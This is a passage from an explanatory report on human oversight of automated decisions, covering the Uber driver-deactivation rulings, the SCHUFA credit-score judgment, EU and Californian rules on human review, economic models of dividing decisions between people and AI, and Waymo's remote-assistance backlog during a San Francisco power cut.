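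Uber replied that people had made the decisions. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Suspected cases then went to Uber's operational risk team. WageIndicator's *March 2021* explains that the company deactivated a driver only after two team members agreed. Under internal protocols, they had to consider other facts as well as the software's signal. In March 2021 the district court accepted that the decisions were not solely automated.

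This review was strong on paper because two people had to agree and had written instructions to look beyond the alert. But two reviewers who read the same alert are not independent checks on it. If the location data behind the alert are wrong, both will probably reach the same wrong conclusion unless one of them seeks other evidence.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the finding on 4 April 2023. Uber had said that staff in Kraków investigated each case by hand, but WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the judges found nothing to show this work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". They noted that Uber gave no examples or figures of cases in which staff had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, says the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely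 on "humans in the loop".

The court ruled for three of the drivers on this point but not for the fourth. BDK Advokati explains that Uber held a personal interview with the fourth driver before closing the account, and the judges thought this made real human intervention plausible enough. In the other three cases they saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the driver or explained how its staff influenced the outcome.

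An interview with the driver can bring in facts that the software lacks and that two employees in another country could not get by reading an alert. It is also much easier to verify than an employee's claim to have thought carefully. It doesn't prove that the review was good, because the interviewer may have already decided or may misunderstand the driver. On this reading of Article 22, a nominal approval isn't enough, and a firm that relies on a human decision has to be able to show what the human contributed.

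The drivers also wanted to know how the software had judged them. Uber argued that the information was a trade secret and would help fraudsters, but the court held that these reasons did not justify a complete refusal. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary, that the court largely granted the information requests in this and two related cases. But in October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

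A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch regulator's main finding was that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud and permanently removed those with persistently low ratings, without any human involvement, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) reports that Uber says it will appeal and that its policies include human reviews and opportunities for drivers to dispute decisions.

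The regulator's finding about temporary blocks shows a limit of reviewing decisions afterwards. A driver who gets his account back after two weeks has still lost two weeks' income. If the software can block him at once and a person looks at the case later, the reviewer can only affect how long he goes without income.

In a later collective action on behalf of drivers, described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber breaches Article 22 by using software to set drivers' pay for each trip and choose which driver is offered it. Uber could hardly have two employees discuss every fare before a passenger gets a car. If the court accepts that these are significant decisions and that no exception applies, Uber would have to change how it sets pay, because adding reviewers would not be realistic.

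### The SCHUFA ruling

Firms can also divide a decision so that nobody seems to have automated it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The lender could say that one of its employees had decided, but that employee would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

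In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The agency therefore cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR merely because a person at the lender completes the paperwork.

The same reasoning could apply in hiring. If a European employer rejects nearly everyone whom a supplier's software scores below 60, the supplier may be making automated decisions about applicants, even though a recruiter submits each rejection. That is much harder to argue if the recruiter reads each application and often interviews people with low scores. The ruling did not set a numerical threshold, so a record of how often recruiters depart from the score would be useful evidence for either side.

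### The AI Act's duties of oversight

The AI Act classes most software for hiring and managing workers as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override it and stop it. The article also explicitly requires the provider to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since a manager who knows about automation bias may still have only six minutes for each name.

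Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A retailer that appointed a clerk with no power to change the promotion list would not meet this requirement.

But neither article requires a person to decide each workplace case, or to review a minimum number of them. A trained manager who can override the system but never does might satisfy the wording. The Act regulates whether people can intervene more than whether they do, so it protects better against Elish's problem than against Green's. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for workplace systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

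### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive is stricter for platform workers, including the self-employed. A decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or to do anything equally harmful, must be "taken by a human being". The directive makes no exception for consent or for decisions that a contract makes necessary. Blocking an account automatically and reviewing the block the following week would appear to break this rule, because the suspension itself needs a human decision.

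The directive does not define how much thought counts as taking a decision, so a platform might try to have an employee simply approve a list of suspensions. Other provisions make that risky. The people who oversee the software must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Without this protection, which most oversight rules lack, a reviewer may lose more by refusing a decision than by approving it.

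The platform must also give written reasons for a suspension or termination by the day it takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks with a precise and adequately supported answer. An employee who approved 200 suspensions in an hour would struggle to write such reasons. But a language model could write them for her, so a court may need to ask who knew the reasons at the time of the decision.

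A directive takes effect through national laws, and EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. This directive does not cover the retailer's deputies, because they work in shops and not through a platform.

### California's law on dismissal

California enacted its law on the second attempt. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring and promotion, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" for even the most innocuous tools, HR Dive reports. The narrower SB 947, which he signed on 30 September 2026, covers only discipline and dismissal. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, from the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes it as the first such law in the United States.

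Under *SB 947*, as reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on the system, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must give the employee a written notice stating that it relied primarily on such a system and that a person reviewed the decision, with contact details for someone who can explain more. On request, it must also describe the employee's data that the system used.

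A signature alone would not satisfy these rules, because the reviewer has to compare the output with something. The law also makes empty reviews harder to defend, because once it is established that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary or deactivation decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Judges in Amsterdam placed much the same burden on Uber.

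The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that broke the law once in each of 40 dismissals would owe $20,000. That would be a small sum for a large retailer, but a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees, or order the employer to stop.

The word "primarily" may cause more trouble than "solely". The law does not define it, and an employer that treats a score as one factor among several does not need anyone to corroborate it. A manager may sincerely believe she gave the score little weight, even though it first drew her attention to the employee.

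The final text also requires less of the reviewer than the early descriptions suggested. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill, his office said in *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* that it would require "independent verification" and ban systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do. Under the signed law, a reviewer may corroborate an output with the same data the software used. The law also bars predictions only where an employer uses them to punish workers for exercising their legal rights, so it would not stop the retailer from scoring staff on how likely they are to leave.

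Suppose the retailer had a shop in California, and its software recommended dismissing an assistant for missing 12 shifts. A manager opens the attendance records, counts 12 absences and confirms the decision. She has looked at real data and reached her own conclusion, which may well be enough under the law. But the software counted the same 12 entries, which all date from the weeks when the flood had closed the shop. The law allows her to interview witnesses or ask the supervisor, either of which would reveal the mistake, but it does not require her to.

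## How should decisions be divided between algorithms and people?

A law can require a manager to check a dismissal, but it can't make her phone the shop and ask what happened. She has more reason to call if what she learns can change the decision.

### Authority and effort

Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) credits the distinction to Aghion and Tirole (1997). A regional manager who approves 40 software-recommended promotions in a morning has formal authority over them, but the software has most of the real authority.

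*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that can give a decision to an employee or to an AI system. The AI's choices are closer to what the firm wants, since the employee has her own preferences. But the firm may also want the employee to find out what each choice would be worth. That takes effort, and she has less reason to make that effort if her findings won't affect the result.

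Suppose two deputies want to run a shop, and the retailer's software picks the better one 70 percent of the time. If the regional manager visits both deputies at work, she picks the better one 90 percent of the time, even allowing for her favouritism. The visits take time and trouble that she values at £150, and appointing the better deputy is worth £1,000 to her. If the software decides, the visits change nothing, so she doesn't make them. If she decides, they raise her chance of appointing the better deputy by 20 percentage points, which is worth £200 to her, so she makes them.

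Now the retailer improves the software until it is right 80 percent of the time. The visits would add only 10 percentage points, worth £100, so the manager copies the software's choice. The firm now makes good appointments 80 percent of the time instead of 90, even though its software is better.

Athey and colleagues find that a firm that wants effort from its staff is more likely to let them make the decision, to spend less on making the AI reliable, and to adopt an AI system that may be biased. A manager who expects the AI to be biased has more reason to investigate the matter herself.

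The retailer could double the manager's reward for a good appointment to £2,000 instead of deliberately buying worse software. The visits would then be worth £200 to her even with the better software. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations "need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does part of their jobs.

There is some evidence that people put in less effort when the software they use is better. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, cite a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) in which more precise AI assessments reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40 percent. The recruiters did better overall with a less precise AI. In their own experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found a smaller loss of effort, which did hardly any harm.

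### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

The retailer can divide decisions of the same kind between decision makers case by case. Agarwal and colleagues tested one way to do this. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. GPT-4o, a leading AI model in 2024, had estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 80 percent of the statements given an 80 percent probability were true.

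Anyone who simply follows a calibrated estimate is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Write V(x) for how often people are right when they see the estimate and then decide for themselves. To get the most correct answers, a firm should send a case to a person when

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

and leave it to the AI otherwise. When the AI put the probability at 50 percent, people were right 62 percent of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than tossing a coin. When it put the probability at 81 percent, people were right only about 79 percent of the time, because they sometimes overruled it wrongly. The best division gave people the statements that the AI rated between 33 and 69 percent.

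Agarwal and colleagues then tried several arrangements on new participants:

| Who decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Having people make the final decision on every statement with the AI's help worked slightly worse than letting the AI decide alone. Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than either, and took 55 percent less of people's time than having them decide every one. Showing people the AI's estimate for the statements they kept added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

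Earlier research on radiologists pointed to a similar conclusion as the research on online volunteers, though the two groups are very different. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, unless the radiologists' mistakes could be corrected, the best system would usually give a case to either a person or the AI alone, rather than to a person with the AI's help.

The right division changes as software improves. Agarwal and colleagues used their estimates of V to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which judged 86.4 percent of the statements correctly when it could search the web. The best division would send 13.9 percent of statements to people, compared with 45.5 percent for GPT-4o. But involving people would add only 0.4 points to accuracy, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o, and letting them make the final decision on every statement would lower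 it to 83.0 percent. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* proposes adjusting an AI's authority continuously as evidence about it comes in.

This method works only if the software reports low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. The retailer's sales model indicated no uncertainty when it predicted 280 packs after the panic, and the ranking's low score for the deputy with the flooded shop carried as much confidence as any other score. A rule based on confidence would not have referred either case to a person. Agarwal and colleagues note that a firm can recalibrate its software when conditions shift slowly, but panic buying ends before the firm has enough new data. The firm therefore needs other reasons to refer a case, such as an unusual input, a report from a shop or an objection from the person concerned.

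### When does review pay?

A simple sum shows what a review has to achieve. Suppose a model is wrong in a share q of cases. A reviewer catches such a case with probability d, which gains the firm G. She wrongly overrides a sound decision with probability f, which loses the firm L, and each review costs c. Review pays on average if

q × d × G > (1 − q) × f × L + c.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model is wrong in 2 percent of cases. The reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors, saving £1,000 each time, and spoils 5 percent of the sound decisions, losing £200 each time. Each review costs £1. The gain per case is 0.02 × 0.6 × £1,000 = £12, and the cost is 0.98 × 0.05 × £200 + £1 = £10.80, so review leaves the firm £1.20 better off per case. If the reviewer spoils 10 percent of the sound decisions, the cost rises to £20.60 and the firm would do better without review.

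Her time accounts for only £1 of the £10.80, and bad overrides account for the rest, so the firm would lose money by hurrying her. Halving her time on each case would save 50p, but if she then caught 50 percent of the errors instead of 60, the firm would lose £2.

Choosing the right cases for people to review matters more. Suppose that in every 1,000 cases, the software is unsure about 100 and gets 11 of those wrong, and it gets 9 of the other 900 wrong. Reviewing only the 100 unsure cases gains the firm £5,610. Reviewing all 1,000 gains only £1,200, because checking the other 900 loses £4,410.

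A retailer could estimate these quantities from its own records. It could have a random sample of cases checked independently to measure how often the model is wrong, and plant errors to measure how many the reviewer catches. It could also count how many correct decisions she makes wrong by looking at her changes to cases already found correct.

If a shock makes the model wrong half the time, and the reviewer goes back to spoiling only 5 percent of sound decisions, each review gains £300 and costs £6. The reviewer adds almost nothing in ordinary weeks, but she now adds £294 a case, provided that she still recognises errors as well as before and doesn't overreact to the news.

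### When many cases need help at once

The reviewer also needs enough time to check the forecasts. Suppose the retailer makes 1,000 forecasts a week and its reviewer has time to check 100. In the week of the shock, 900 forecasts go out unchecked, and the firm misses a gain of 900 × £294 = £264,600.

The retailer could pay people to stand by. If that costs as much as reviewing, cover for the other 900 forecasts comes to £900 a week. The retailer should buy the cover if a shock arrives once in 200 weeks, because it is then worth £1,323 a week on average, but not if a shock arrives once in ten years, when it is worth about £509. The retailer can't tell from its ten quiet years of records which rate is closer to the truth.

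Giving an existing reviewer more to oversee also has a drawback. In slides about their research, Agrawal and colleagues consider the case where a person's judgement gets worse as she oversees more situations. Beyond some point, the machine then has the real authority, regardless of who is nominally in charge.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed a limit in how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, divides decisions between its cars and its staff. Fortune (2025) reports that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

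In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours of the power cut. At about 5 p.m., requests to its remote staff rose well above normal. The staff fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and in which the car needed outside help. Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that in more than 96 percent of the stops the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

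These figures come from the company, which has an interest in playing down the disruption. Fortune reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) later accused the industry of a "stunning lack of transparency" about its use of remote staff.

Waymo has about 70 remote employees on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026), published two months after the power cut. They answer requests as they arrive rather than watching the cars continuously. This works when cars get into difficulty at different times, but a power cut causes the same problem for many of them at once.

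Even a small excess of requests soon causes long waits. If a team can answer 20 requests a minute from cars and usually gets 10, no car waits long. But if a power cut raises requests to 25 a minute, the backlog grows by 5 every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the next will wait 15 minutes, although every employee is working as fast and as accurately as before.

In this case the human check was part of the problem. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and decided afterwards that they no longer suited the size of its fleet. It set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and added a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. The safety of this last change depends on how often remote staff used to tell a car to wait.

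The retailer could handle a panic in a similar way. Its reviewer can't correct 1,000 forecasts, but she can tell head office that shoppers are stocking up, and head office can cap every shop's order at the usual 100 packs. If a shop then sells only 40, it has 60 left over instead of 240. The cap is crude, and some shops will run short, but it takes one decision and applies to every shop on the same day. In a shock, a person's time may be better spent deciding whether to keep using the model than correcting its outputs one by one.

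### Keeping reviewers in practice

A reviewer who rarely decides alone may decide badly when she has to. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help spot adenomas. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found adenomas 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4 percent of the time in the three months after.

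The study compared two periods and was not randomised, so a change in patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The effect may even be reversed for beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later independent colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, though the study included only six doctors. An AI system that points things out could plausibly teach novices what to look for while allowing experts to stop looking for themselves.

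If the retailer's reviewer declined by about a fifth, as the Polish doctors did, she would catch 47 percent of the model's errors instead of 60 percent. The gain from each review in an ordinary week would fall from £12 to £9.40, less than the £10.80 cost. In a shock, the gain would still be £235. But a firm that judges her by ordinary weeks may dismiss her and then have no reviewer when a shock comes.

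Selective referral could make the loss of skill worse. If the software handles all the easy cases, the reviewer may forget what a normal case looks like and so find it harder to recognise an abnormal one. The retailer could have her forecast some ordinary weeks without seeing the model's figure, and work through past shocks with the outcome hidden. This practice would take time and make the forecasts for those cases slightly worse. The retailer could test whether it was working by planting errors for her to find.

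### Matching people to the weaknesses

The calculation for review covers only the correction of wrong outputs. It largely leaves out employees who resent a correct decision or object to the criteria.

If staff resent an algorithm's decisions, the organisation needs a person who can explain them and hear appeals. Suppose 200 of the retailer's staff miss out on promotion each year, and a manager on £30 an hour spends half an hour with each. That costs £3,000, less than the £5,000 a year the retailer lost when one disappointed deputy stopped helping out. The manager also needs to know the real reasons for each score and have the power to reopen a case. The retailer may have to use simpler software whose scores she can explain.

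Appeals can also make decisions more accurate, because they are another way of choosing which cases to review. The deputy whose shop flooded will appeal, while most people with an accurate score won't have as good a reason to. If one appeal in ten concerns a real error, each review gains £60 on average, using the earlier numbers, and costs £10. But employees who distrust the system may never appeal, so the retailer should also check some cases that nobody has appealed.

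The deputy with small children needs someone to reconsider the late-shift criterion before the software scores anyone. A group that spends ten days a year on goals and fairness standards costs about the same whether the firm ranks 50 employees or 5,000. The greater expense may be lost sales growth. If late shifts do predict growth, dropping the criterion will mean losing some of it, and someone senior has to decide how much the firm is willing to give up. A mistake at this stage affects every employee on the list, which is a reason to include some of them in the group.

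When something new happens, a reviewer is useful if she knows something the software doesn't. At the retailer, this is a reason to choose a shop manager or regional manager as the reviewer over a head office analyst who reads the same data as the software.

Often she needs only the power to correct facts. If she enters the dates of the flood and the software recalculates the ranking, she can't use the correction to move a favourite up the list. If the software has no place to record an event, she needs the power to override the ranking, and the firm has to accept some bad overrides.

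The argument about effort also applies to the regional manager. If her opinion never changes a promotion, she has little reason to visit her deputies, and after a few years she will know nothing about them that isn't in the software's data. If the retailer uses the ranking to decide most promotions, it should reward managers for the facts they report, so that they keep gathering information the software lacks.

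### What the sum leaves out

Whether human review is worth its cost also depends on whose gains and losses the firm counts. An employee dismissed because of a wrong score loses his income, while the firm may lose only the cost of replacing him. If the firm counts only its own money, it will undervalue catching the error and review too few dismissals.

Even a firm that counted everyone's losses would miss one reason to involve a person. If software correctly identifies an employee for dismissal under rules that everyone accepts, a hearing won't change the result, so the firm would count it only as a loss. The employee may still reasonably think that a person should hear her before she loses her job, and that handling her case entirely by machine would offend her dignity.

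The firm could include the value of being heard in the benefits of review. With the reviewer who spoils 10 percent of sound decisions, the cost exceeds the gain by £8.60 a case, so review would be worthwhile if a hearing were worth more than that to each employee. For a dismissal, it almost certainly is. But people who consider a hearing a right will object to pricing it. In their view, the firm should hear every employee it means to dismiss and use the calculation only to decide how much further checking to do. The EU's rules for platform workers take this approach to terminations by requiring a human decision however accurate the software is.
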